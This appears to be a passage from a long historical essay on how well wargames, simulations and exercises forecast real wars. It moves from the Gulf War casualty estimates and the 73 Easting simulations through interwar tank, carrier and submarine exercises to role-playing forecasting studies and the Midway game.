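The table uses the official count of 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, as quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Anderson gives 102 killed and 417 wounded, a total of 519. Dupuy counted 503 casualties in mid-March 1991, including 21 missing. Such early counts changed as the services traced the missing and revised the number of wounded. Some totals also include accidents. Brookings' *Counting Casualties* puts American deaths at just under 400 because it includes the 235 Americans who died in the theatre from causes other than enemy action.

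A single event could change the number killed considerably. *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War* reports that one Scud missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. That is nearly a fifth of all the Americans killed in action, and no model of the ground battle would have included the strike.

The Army's forecast of 20,000 casualties was 39 times Anderson's count of 519 and 33 times the official count of 615. Dupuy's 3,337 was 6.4 times Anderson's count and 5.4 times the official one. His 5,759 was too high by a factor of 9 to 11, so the error depends more on which forecast is used than on which count. The Dupuy Institute has listed his forecast among its successes, but it conceded in a detailed assessment that actual casualties fell below his margin of error, which went no lower than 1,451 for plans that included a ground attack. The low ends of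 Epstein's and Posen's ranges were about as close as Dupuy's 3,337.

Dupuy's forecast of 30 to 42 days came close to the war's actual length, 43 days by his count, because two errors cancelled out. He expected 20 to 28 days of bombing alone and 10 to 14 days of ground fighting. The bombing lasted longer than that, and the ground war took a third to a half as long as he expected. Schwarzkopf's headquarters had planned for 14 to 19 days of bombing. In his introduction, Anderson compares Dupuy's total with the 100 hours of ground fighting, but the total includes the air campaign.

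Anderson also reports that Dupuy's forecast falls to 540 casualties, within 4 percent of the outcome, if one adjusts it to a five-day ground war. But nobody knew beforehand that the ground war would take five days. Dupuy similarly recalculated his forecast in his post-mortem. He allowed for the bombing and for Iraqi surprise, raised the Americans' combat effectiveness value (his multiplier for the quality of an army) to a figure he had derived from the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and got 496 casualties. He made these three adjustments after the war, with only one result to match. The Dupuy Institute points out that nobody can check the recalculation because its details are missing.

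Mearsheimer's forecast of under 1,000 American deaths came closest, though a ceiling is easier to get right than an estimate. He first published it on 15 January and repeated it three weeks into the bombing in *Liberation in Less Than a Week* (Mearsheimer 1991), in the *New York Times*. He wrote that Iraqi troops fought well from fortified positions but were inept in mobile tank battles, which the US Army had spent forty years training for. He wrongly expected the Americans to break through on the Saudi-Kuwaiti border, in what would probably be the only large battle, while the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stayed out of the way. The main attack went round to the west, and the heaviest fighting was against the Guard. His forecast depended mostly on the gap in quality between the armies, which was large enough to make up for these mistakes.

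The other forecasters had a reasonable defence, since no earlier war had looked like this one. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculated that the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. At ten times the coalition's rate, about 1,600 of the 540,000 Americans would have died. Posen's low figure and both of Dupuy's are below that, so they were closer than a forecast that assumed another Six-Day War would have been. The Army's estimate can't be defended this way, because it implied losses far heavier than Israel's.

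Because the forecasts overestimated casualties, the Army Reserve prepared 10,000 hospital beds and called up all or part of its 24 augmentation hospitals, and the services ordered 16,000 body bags. Medical planners should err on the high side, but the fear of heavy losses also affected the fighting. Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that some American units advanced too cautiously because they had been misled by models and by training simulations in which every enemy fought to the death. The models had predicted the air campaign well because they could calculate whether a radar would detect an aircraft, but they couldn't calculate whether Iraqi soldiers would fight or surrender.

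### Refighting 73 Easting

Biddle thought that neither American weapons nor Iraqi weakness alone could explain the low losses. His main evidence was a battle on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. Three troops of American cavalry, with 68 armoured vehicles in total, ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

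The American gunners hit with 182 of their 215 shots at ranges of up to 2,000 metres, better than peacetime proving-ground standards. Usually, riflemen and missiles perform far worse in battle than in tests. Biddle argues that the Iraqis made the battle resemble a proving ground. They had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand could not stop a tank round, and it showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqi forward posts sent no warning. After weeks of bombing, many crews had got used to sheltering away from their vehicles, and when the first shells landed, some took them for another air raid and ran for cover. In one sector, about 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

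Soon after the war, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon, helped reconstruct the battle almost minute by minute. Orlansky and Thorpe describe this work in *73 Easting*. Biddle's article used these data in Janus, an Army simulation. The analysts first reproduced the battle, then changed the Iraqi errors and the American advantages and ran it again.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
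|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
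| All, but the attackers arrive strung out | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

Correcting the Iraqis' poor positions raised American losses by three vehicles and correcting their lack of warning raised them by none, but correcting both raised them by nearly 48. Losses rose about 25 times, whereas multiplying the separate effects would give a rise of about two and a half times. Either error alone was enough to lose the Iraqis the battle, so correcting only one helped them little. When the Iraqis had warning but poor positions, the Americans still saw them through the sandstorm and fired from out of their sight. When they had good positions but no warning, the Americans reached their tanks before the crews were ready.

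When the Iraqis made neither mistake, they kept their tanks hidden below ground until the Americans were close enough to see. The thermal sights then had nothing to detect at long range, so both sides fought at short range.

In Janus, every crew is as skilled as an American crew unless the analyst enters mistakes by hand. A forecaster who kept this default would have expected the Americans to lose almost 50 vehicles instead of 2, an error about as large as the Army's error in forecasting casualties. The default cannot fully explain the Army's error, because the Army's forecast came partly from loss tables, but those tables also left out how badly the Iraqis would fight.

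Biddle already knew the result of the battle he was explaining, and he chose which mistakes to enter. The figure of almost 50 also depends on letting the Iraqi tanks wait out of sight. The Army's own runs improved the Iraqi positions too but left the tanks' turrets exposed, and Biddle says the results looked much more like his runs in which the Iraqis still made one mistake. Exercises at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert provide some support. A permanent opposing force there plays a unit with T-72s, the best Iraqi tank, and almost always beats visiting units with M1A1s. However, the exercises don't involve real fire, and the opposing force knows the ground.

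### Air power, numbers and the will to fight

Dupuy put his underestimate of the air campaign first among the reasons his forecast was wrong. He had also assumed far more Iraqi troops than there were. A US Air Force survey, summarised by the Dupuy Institute, found about 336,000 Iraqi troops in and near Kuwait in January, not 480,000. Planners had counted Iraqi divisions on the map, but many were at about half strength. During the bombing, 25 to 30 percent of the troops deserted and about 10 percent became casualties, which left 200,000 to 220,000. *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reports a House committee's estimate of as few as 183,000.

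Biddle accepts these numbers but doubts that they explain the coalition's low losses. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the Republican Guard had lost less than 24 percent of its tanks. He estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, 600 Iraqi tanks would have destroyed 80, but all the Iraqi armour destroyed only 15 tanks and perhaps 25 other vehicles. At 73 Easting, the Iraqis also outnumbered the force attacking them.

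Even so, air power had a large effect in the simulations. When the Americans had no thermal sights and the Iraqis made both mistakes, also removing American control of the air raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 40. Aircraft limited these losses by keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks, whether or not they hit any tanks, so a count of surviving Iraqi vehicles understates what the bombing achieved.

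Mueller (1995) gave a different reply in *The Perfect Enemy*, arguing that the Iraqis mostly went through the motions and that whatever will to fight they had was largely gone before the first bomb fell. If he is right, the forecasters' main mistake was to expect the Iraqis to fight. Many front-line conscripts did surrender at the first chance, but the Republican Guard did not. At 73 Easting, Iraqi infantry fired on American vehicles from a few hundred metres away, Iraqi tanks counterattacked after dark, and some 600 Iraqis became casualties. Biddle adds that lack of skill can't by itself explain the result, since other badly outclassed armies, such as the Italians in North Africa in 1941, inflicted at least ten times the losses.

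The evidence from the Marines' part of the front is harder to interpret. Most of their tanks were 1960s models without thermal sights, but they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, which counts against explanations based on ground technology. In Biddle's own simulations, American losses rose from 2 to 16 without the sights, but he can answer that control of the air kept the Marines' losses low. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty. Biddle thinks many of the crews were in shelters and had no time to get back, whereas on Mueller's account they did not intend to fight. The empty vehicles fit both explanations. Biddle has good evidence that the Guard's tanks had crews, because they had driven to their positions only days before, but this doesn't apply to the units facing the Marines.

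The dispute affects how far a forecaster can rely on past wars. In Dupuy's model, an army's combat effectiveness value multiplies its strength by the same amount whatever weapons it has, so a value from 1973 should still work in 1991. If Biddle is right, better weapons increase the penalty for each mistake, and the same gap in skill produces a more lopsided result than it used to. Planners who used a value from an older war would then forecast too many casualties against a weak army, and those who used one from the Gulf War would forecast too few against a strong army. Biddle worried about the second error because by 1996 the Pentagon was using the Gulf War to judge how large a force it would need in the next war.

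## Exercises and umpires: tanks, aircraft carriers and submarines between the world wars

The Janus runs of 73 Easting depended heavily on what the analysts assumed about the crews' skill. Umpires in the exercises of the 1920s and 1930s relied on similar assumptions from printed tables. Nobody fired real shells, so someone had to decide in advance how many tanks an anti-tank gun would hit in a minute, or how many bombs would stop an aircraft carrier.

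### What umpires can measure

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 tanks attack ten anti-tank guns across 880 yards of open ground. At 15 miles an hour, the tanks cross it in two minutes. The umpires' table credits each gun with hitting one tank a minute, and any attack that loses a third of its tanks must stop. The guns hit 20 tanks, or 40 percent, so the umpires halt the attack. If the table instead credits each gun with one tank every two minutes, the attackers lose only ten tanks and overrun the guns, even though the soldiers on both sides do exactly the same things.

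A report that "the guns stopped the tanks" would therefore only repeat the table. The umpires did measure the crossing time of two minutes. At three miles an hour, about the speed of the tanks of 1917, the crossing would take ten minutes, and the guns could hit all fifty tanks at either rate. An exercise can give good evidence about movement, who sees whom first and how long orders take, but it adds no evidence about losses beyond the assumptions in the table.

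Wargame designers can check a wargame's tables against past wars, as Livermore did for rifles and artillery in 1883, but not when a weapon is too new to have been used in one. Umpires then rely on their judgement, and they can be pressured. Caffrey describes the yearly staff rides of the German general staff under Kaiser Wilhelm II, who announced the "perfect" plan at the start. Every officer wanted to be on the Kaiser's side, which always won. The older Moltke had asked the most junior officer to speak first, so that nobody would just agree with a senior.

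Later readers can also mistake an assumption for a finding. Halstead notes that the British defence ministry's *Wargaming Handbook* credits the British game of 1905 with anticipating the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for attacking France through Belgium. But the game's scenario already included that attack.

### Tanks on Salisbury Plain

The British army, which had invented the tank, began large trials of a mechanised force in 1927. According to Hansard (1927), the war minister told Parliament that the Experimental Force would come under Colonel Collins at Tidworth, near Salisbury Plain, on 1 May. The War Office's list of its units, printed in Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927), included a tank battalion, an armoured car company, artillery, engineers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. The member of Parliament who raised the matter had asked whether the commander would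 have experience of such troops, but Collins was an infantryman. J. F. C. Fuller, the army's best-known writer on tanks, had turned the post down because he would also have had to run an ordinary infantry brigade and a garrison.

The trials produced some reliable measurements, such as the vehicles' speeds, which differed so much that Collins had to divide the force into fast, medium and slow groups. In September the force beat a larger one of infantry and cavalry. But the defenders had hardly any real anti-tank guns, and soldiers with flags stood in for the missing weapons. The umpires decided what a flag could hit, so the victory is better evidence of the force's speed than of its chances against a well-equipped enemy.

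The army broke up the force in 1928, after a second season, partly because General Montgomery-Massingberd, later the head of the army, thought the trials were harming the morale of the infantry and cavalry.

By 1934 the army had a permanent tank brigade under Percy Hobart. *Tanks Come Home*, a newspaper report from that November, describes the brigade's ninth exercise, its longest move so far, made mostly in darkness. The writer wondered how such a column would affect enemy infantry's morale, since German veterans remembered being unnerved by even the slow tanks of the First World War. Umpires could not judge this, because infantry in an exercise know that the tanks will not run them over.

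That September, Hobart's brigade also took part in the exercise that tank officers resented most. As part of a Mobile Force under George Lindsay, it had to raid deep behind a larger opposing force and escape. General Burnett-Stuart, who directed the exercise, set conditions that made this difficult, partly because he wanted to restore the confidence of the infantry and cavalry after years of losing to tanks. The raid went badly, and supporters of the tank, above all the military journalist Basil Liddell Hart, complained that the umpires had held up the tanks and exaggerated their losses. Lindsay and Hobart had also quarrelled over the plan, and their staff was improvised. Lindsay went to a post in India, and the army did not form an armoured division for another three years.

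It is hard to judge how unfair the rulings were, because most later accounts rely on Liddell Hart and his friends. Umpires did not always favour the older arms. In another exercise, 200 tanks carrying 650 men attacked 2,400 defenders who had mines, anti-tank guns and howitzers. The umpires stopped it because the tank brigade had won so completely. Observers hoped that British infantry would never have to face such an attack in war.

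The Second World War gave each side of this argument some support. In the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, British tank units that attacked German anti-tank guns without infantry or artillery lost heavily, so a table that favoured the guns had some basis. But nerves, which the correspondent had asked about, mattered at least as much. *L'entraînement de l'armée française pendant l'Entre-deux-guerres et la « drôle de guerre »* (Gué, 2019) describes how French units in May 1940 thought they saw German tanks everywhere, and how the panic created chaos that their commanders could not undo.

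France had tested its armoured forces even less. It planned manoeuvres with a heavy armoured division for the autumn of 1937, but the equipment was not ready. The army postponed the trial to 1938 and then cancelled it. Gué writes that when such divisions went into battle in 1940, they had never exercised as complete formations.

### Sixty hours to the Meuse

The German attack of May 1940 through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of Luxembourg and southern Belgium, is the best test of interwar forecasting on land. Officers on both sides had played it out on maps beforehand.

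General André-Gaston Prételat, who was to command the French Second Army in a war, concluded from a map exercise in 1938 that the Germans could reach the river Meuse in 60 hours and cross it within another day. The Germans entered Luxembourg at 5.35 a.m. on 10 May 1940 and reached the Meuse about 57 hours later, on the afternoon of the 12th. Their main attack across the river at Sedan began at 4 p.m. the next day. Prételat's 60-hour estimate was off by a factor of 1.05, making it more accurate than almost any other forecast of the period.

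This part of the problem suited a map exercise. The distance is about 100 kilometres in a straight line, so the Germans averaged less than two kilometres an hour. Roads, rivers and demolitions set the pace more than fighting did. Prételat knew the ground, and he could estimate the pace without knowing how many French guns a dive-bomber could silence.

Prételat's army did little with the result, and colleagues accused him of pessimism. In December 1938 he pointed out weaknesses in the frontier defences, and the following April he planned improvements, but work had hardly started when war broke out. The French staff still expected the main attack farther north, on the Belgian plain, and calculated that the Germans would need eight or nine days to shift it to the Ardennes. On 7 May 1940, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, Prételat's successor at the Second Army,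 General Huntziger, said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking around Sedan. He had one division of older reservists there. Gué found that Second Army units were supposed to spend a third of their time training and the rest digging, but in practice trained for only half a day a week.

French intelligence picked up signs of the attack. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* mentions a report of 13 March about German bridging equipment, and compares the failure to read such signs with the American failure before Pearl Harbor. Reports of tanks gathering opposite Luxembourg did not worry the supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, who thought the area was a staging post on the way to the plain. The French left the sector where the attack came almost undefended, even though Gamelin's intelligence staff credited the Germans with about 7,000 tanks, nearly three times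 the real number.

In the German games, generals argued about how fast the tanks should advance. Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of one of the army groups in the west, had proposed sending the main tank force through the Ardennes. Guderian, the tank general who would lead the attack, recalls in *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten* (1960) a game at Koblenz on 7 February 1940, in which he proposed to cross the Meuse at Sedan on the fifth day. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, called this "senseless". He wanted the tanks to reach the river, take bridgeheads at most and wait for the infantry, with a combined attack on the ninth or tenth day at the earliest. A second game, at Mayen a week later, went so badly that Guderian and another general declared they had no confidence in the leadership of the operation.

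On 15 March Guderian gave Hitler a timetable for each day, which can be set beside the war.

| Step | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Belgian frontier defences | Guderian: day 1 | Day 1 |
| Cross the river Semois at Bouillon | Guderian: day 3 | Day 3 |
| Reach the Meuse | Guderian: day 4; Prételat: 60 hours | Day 3, after about 57 hours |
| Attack across the Meuse | Guderian: day 5; Halder: day 9 or 10 | Day 4 |

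Guderian was a day too cautious, and Halder looks wrong by a factor of more than two. But Halder was saying when the army ought to attack, rather than forecasting when it would, and if the Germans had waited, his date would have come true. Nobody can know how an attack on the ninth day would have gone, although the French would have had five more days to bring up reserves. Busch, another general at the March meeting, did make a forecast. He told Guderian, "I don't believe you'll get across!" and was wrong.

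The main evidence in Guderian's favour also comes from Guderian himself. The games helped to convince Halder, who moved towards Manstein's idea during the winter and on 24 February issued a plan that put the main effort through Sedan. *Victory in the West 1940*, a Quarterly Review discussion of Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign, gives more weight to Hitler, whose intervention secured the plan after Halder had first opposed it. These accounts can both be true, since the games could show staff officers that the route was passable while Hitler settled the argument over the risk. Guderian says that even after the plan was issued, he never received orders to do more than win a bridgehead.

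Guderian made more direct use of the games. With only hours to prepare the crossing, his staff took the orders from the Koblenz game out of the files, changed the dates and times and issued them. In another game, with the air force, he and the air general Bruno Loerzer had worked out that aircraft should attack the French guns continuously during the crossing, or pretend to, so that the gunners would stay under cover. Guderian's superiors ordered a single massive strike instead. Loerzer's airmen flew the original plan anyway because, he told Guderian afterwards, the new order had arrived "too late". The French panic at Sedan suggests that the game's planners were right to consider fear as well as hits.

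The attack's success makes the forecast look more reliable than it was. Gué argues that the attack could well have failed against better-commanded French troops. He says that on the afternoon of 14 May, French heavy tanks were ready to attack Guderian's weakly defended left flank but never received the order to advance.

### The War College and the fleet

The US Navy tied its games to its exercises more closely than any army did. Its officers had played wargames at the Naval War College in Rhode Island every year since 1889, and some of those games had influenced the Navy's budget as early as the 1890s, as Caffrey notes. From 1923 to 1940 the fleet also held 21 large exercises at sea, called Fleet Problems. Officers could try an idea in a game at the College, test it with ships, and then play the game again with better figures.

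The U.S. Navy included carriers in its wargames and exercises before it had a real carrier. In the first Fleet Problem, in 1923, battleships stood in for carriers. One aircraft, representing a whole air group, dropped ten miniature bombs near the Gatún Dam on the Panama Canal. The umpires ruled the dam's spillway destroyed, a result that depended entirely on the exercise's rules.

The College's games were more useful for working out which features of a carrier mattered. In a gun battle, ships fire continuously, much as in Lanchester's equations. A carrier delivers its attack in one blow and then has to recover its aircraft, rearm them and launch again, so the number of aircraft in a single strike counts for a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that one aircraft in ten hits its target and that three hits put an enemy carrier out of action. The chance of at least three hits is:

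- with 14 aircraft, 16 percent
- with 42 aircraft, 80 percent

Tripling the number of aircraft makes success five times as likely. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the College, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925. The Navy's first carrier, the small *Langley*, was then operating about 14 aircraft. Reeves pressed the crew to launch and land aircraft faster and to park them on the deck, and within a few years the ship could operate 42.

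The fleet's trials gave the College real figures for how many aircraft a carrier could handle and how fast it could launch and land them, and the College revised its rules to match. Realistic hit rates were harder to get. Crews practised on target ships, including the old battleship *Utah*, which the Navy steered by radio. No guns fired back and no fighters interfered, so the practice scores had the same weakness as the Sparrow missile's test results. In the example, lowering the hit rate from one in ten to one in twenty cuts the chance of success with 42 aircraft from 80 percent to 35 percent.

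In one of the most famous mock raids, during the ninth Fleet Problem in January 1929, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet with a single cruiser as escort, made a wide sweep to the south and launched about 70 aircraft at the Panama Canal before dawn. The umpires credited them with putting locks out of action. Later that day they ruled *Saratoga* sunk three times, but the ship kept sailing because the Navy still needed it for training. The damage to the locks was only the umpires' ruling, but the carrier really did get within range, and the defenders really did fail to stop it in time.

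Admiral Harry Yarnell led a mock raid on Pearl Harbor on Sunday 7 February 1932, during a joint Army and Navy exercise held just before that year's Fleet Problem. He left his slower ships behind, took the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* towards Oahu in bad weather, and sent in 152 aircraft at dawn. The defenders disputed the damage. According to the official critique, it was doubtful that carriers could attack Oahu against strong defending aircraft without serious risk to themselves and heavy aircraft losses. In 1938 *Saratoga* launched another surprise raid there.

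On Sunday 7 December 1941 six Japanese carriers attacked with about 350 aircraft, lost 29 and escaped undamaged. The attack closely matched Yarnell's raid in its day of the week, direction and surprise. The critique was wrong about the losses because its forecast depended on defenders getting their aircraft into the air, and most were on the ground when the Japanese arrived. American officers had twice seen that carriers could reach Oahu unnoticed, but they relied too much on the damage they expected defenders to do afterwards.

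The exercises gave the Navy little practice in operating several carriers as one force, the way the Japanese did in December 1941. For most of the period it had only two or three big carriers and often had to put them on opposite sides. American commanders learned from this that whichever carrier found the other first would probably win, which held up well in 1942.

Umpires also taught American submarine captains the wrong habits. Exercise rules used guessed hit rates that gave aircraft and ships with sonar a good chance of destroying any submarine they detected, and captains who exposed themselves could expect criticism. The rules influenced which officers were promoted, and many captains learned to attack from deep water, aiming by sound alone, which seldom worked against real ships. In 1942 the Navy replaced about three in ten of its submarine captains, mostly because they had sunk too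 few ships.

### "Absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics"

After the war Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the College in the early 1920s and commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, said that officers there had fought the war with Japan so often in these games that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics toward the end of the war". Writers on wargaming often repeat this quotation. *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) takes the wording from a naval news site.

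Much of the record supports Nimitz on the general course of the war. Students at the College played well over a hundred games against Japan. In early games, players often sent the battle fleet straight across the Pacific to save the Philippines, and it tended to arrive damaged, short of fuel and far from a dockyard. By the mid-1930s players expected the fleet to advance more slowly and take islands for bases on the way, roughly as it did from 1943. The Fleet Problems also gave the Navy practice in refuelling at sea, which the advance required.

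His claim is wrong about weapons. The Japanese Long Lance torpedo, missing from the College's 1936 rules, repeatedly surprised American captains in the night battles around the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943, and some of them blamed their losses on submarines or mines. In the first major battle, off Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in well under an hour. The Navy also misjudged its own torpedo. The Mark 14 ran too deep and its exploders often failed, partly because the Navy had fired so few live ones in peacetime to save money, and crews did not have a reliable version until late 1943. No game could reveal the fault, because under the rules any torpedo that hit would explode.

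The players also misjudged how submarines would be used. In prewar games and exercises, American officers mostly had them scout for the battle fleet and attack warships. On the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, the Navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping, and its submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

Nimitz may still have been describing his own experience honestly. Breeze points to a part of his remark that people usually overlook, that "so many people" had played the war "in so many different ways". With more than a hundred games, almost any event in the war would resemble something that somebody had tried. That variety makes commanders hard to surprise, which is what Perla and McGrady claim for wargames, but it is not a forecast, because a forecaster has to say which of the games the war will follow. The players of the first Ukraine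 game made a similar claim.

### Sonar in good weather

British naval officers drew a firmer but worse conclusion from their exercises than the Americans did. German submarines had nearly cut off Britain's supplies in 1917. Between the wars the Royal Navy fitted its escorts with sonar, which it called asdic. Asdic sends a pulse of sound through the water, and the operator listens for an echo from the submarine's hull. In exercises the escorts found submerged submarines often enough that in 1937 the Admiralty told a committee on the defence of shipping that submarines should never again be able to threaten Britain as they had in 1917.

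The exercises were mostly short and held in daylight and fair weather, in areas where the escorts knew a submarine was waiting. Finding a submarine was also only the first step in sinking it. An escort lost the echo in the last couple of hundred yards before it passed over the target, so its crew had to guess where to drop their depth charges, and the submarine had time to turn. Crews could not safely test a depth-charge attack on a real submarine in peacetime, so umpires had to judge the result.

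The more damaging assumption was that submarines would attack under water. Sonar could hardly detect a submarine on the surface, where its echo got lost among the waves. German captains had already attacked convoys on the surface at night in the First World War. Karl Dönitz did so in the Mediterranean in October 1918. By 1939 he commanded Germany's U-boats, and that year he published a book recommending such attacks. If, for illustration, escorts detected 80 percent of submerged attackers but only 5 percent of surfaced ones, and nine attacks in ten came on the surface, they would detect 12.5 percent overall. An exercise result of 80 percent could then be accurate for submerged attacks but more than six times too high as a forecast.

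In games of the early 1930s, German officers revived the idea of sending U-boats to attack in groups on the surface. Dönitz tried it at sea from 1937, with further trials in the Atlantic and the Baltic in the spring and summer of 1939. In the winter of 1938–39 he played a game against convoys that were free to use the whole Atlantic. He concluded that the boats Germany had or planned could inflict only pinpricks in the next few years, and he later asked for at least 300. The game also led him to think that nobody could direct such attacks from shore, so he ordered some boats with extra radio equipment for a commander at sea. He was wrong, and during the war he controlled the groups by radio from his headquarters on land. His exercises resembled the battle that followed much more closely than the British ones did, although he too was wrong about how long his few boats would remain only a nuisance.

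Germany went to war with 57 U-boats, fewer than half of them fit for the Atlantic. After the fall of France gave them bases on the Atlantic coast, a handful were enough to do serious damage to a convoy. On the night of 18 October 1940 a group attacked convoy SC 7, on its way from Canada with 35 merchant ships. Otto Kretschmer took *U-99* between the columns of ships on the surface, where the escorts' sonar was useless and lookouts could barely see its low shape in the dark. The convoy lost 20 ships. The next night many of the same boats attacked convoy HX 79, which had a stronger escort, and sank 12 of its 49 ships. The escorts did not sink any U-boats in either battle. The Royal Navy did not set up a unit to study such attacks through wargames until early 1942.

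## Playing the enemy: what human players foresee, from Midway to Iran

The umpires of the 1920s and 1930s mostly had to judge what weapons would do. Wargames are supposed to be better at forecasting what each side will choose to do, because somebody has to play the enemy. Researchers have tested this on real disputes, using players who did not know the outcomes. Officials have also played out several wars before they began.

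### Students against game theorists

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting what the parties to a dispute will decide, using short descriptions of six real conflicts. One group of 290 people read a description and predicted the outcome using their own judgement. Another 21 forecasters were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. Finally, 933 people, about six for each forecast, took the parts of those involved and acted out the dispute, and their decision counted as the forecast. The role-players were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the people using their own judgement 28 percent.

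Commentators suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasts, such as competition for a market and quarrels over a shared resource. Green also dropped one of the original six because its parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for four of the eight conflicts and the average for all eight.

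| Conflict | Guessing | Students using judgement | Game theorists | Students role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Average of all eight | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The Euphrates dispute is the closest to a wargame. Syria was filling the reservoir behind a dam it had built, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries were massing troops on the border. Nine of the ten role-playing groups correctly forecast that Syria would release more water and that there would be no war.

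The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be one in 256. Knowledge of the subject seems to help forecasters little. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a later study by Green and J. Scott Armstrong in which experts using their own judgement were right 32 percent of the time and students 29 percent.

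Green and Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, produced most of this evidence themselves. Armstrong had tested role-playing before Green did, and had arranged for the journal to accept Green's first paper if Green answered the reviewers' concerns reasonably. Armstrong answered some of those concerns himself in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He argued that the design had favoured the game theorists because they had volunteered, while many of the students were a captive audience in class. But he conceded that the researchers running the sessions expected role-playing to win, and he wanted a believer in game theory to repeat the study. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested their judgement more than their theory.

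A more serious limit for wargames is that forecasters chose the outcome from a list, and for six of the eight conflicts the researchers had drawn up the list after the dispute was over. The right answer was therefore always on the list, while real planners have to think of it themselves. Green's conflicts also ended in a single decision, usually after a meeting, but a war involves hundreds of decisions, many of which depend on what weapons have just done.

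Most wargames are played only once, so the 62 percent average is the fairest guide to their accuracy. When Green took the most common answer from all the groups that played the same conflict, it was right in seven cases out of eight.

Repeated play also produces a probability. Armstrong and a colleague studied a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal. People using their own judgement put the chance that the two sides would cancel their contract at 12 percent, while role-playing gave 42 percent. The two sides did cancel, so the Brier scores are 0.77 for judgement and 0.34 for role-playing. That gives role-playing a skill of 0.57 relative to judgement, though from only one negotiation.

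People do not always believe such forecasts. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three competing companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, had its executives play the three companies' managers to see how they would behave in the new market. The result contradicted what the executives believed, so they ignored it. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

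### Vietnam and Midway

American officials did much the same in the two SIGMA games of April and September 1964. The players included General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, and McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. The American side put growing military pressure on North Vietnam, including bombing, but the players on the other side refused to give in and stepped up the war in the south. In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder and landed its first Marine combat units. North Vietnam kept fighting, and by the end of 1968 more than half a million American troops were in the country.

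The officials had some reason to doubt the games, since the control group, not the players, had judged the effect of the bombing. LeMay wanted a heavier and faster campaign than the gradual one in the games. Early in 1964 a study group led from the State Department had already concluded, without a game, that bombing the North would probably not make Hanoi stop. The SIGMA games were therefore a much better guide than the hopes of the president's senior advisers, but not much better than the views of the doubters in those advisers' own departments.

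In the best-known story of a wargame whose results were disregarded, the Japanese navy played the Battle of Midway in advance and lost several carriers, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. An October 2002 article from the U.S. Naval Institute tells the story as fact.

The fuller account of the Midway game comes from a 1951 book by two Japanese naval airmen, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In early May 1942 the fleet's staff played the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*. When American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and got nine hits, which sank *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the game's director, reduced the hits to three, which sank only *Kaga*. He later let *Kaga* return for the next operation. In the real battle on 4 June, American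 aircraft wrecked both ships and two other carriers, and all four sank.

Historians have become more careful with this story. In 2005 Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed that Fuchida had misdescribed important parts of the battle itself, including how close the Japanese were to launching their own strike when the American dive-bombers arrived. Okumiya's account of the game is first-hand, but he published it nine years later, when the result was well known.

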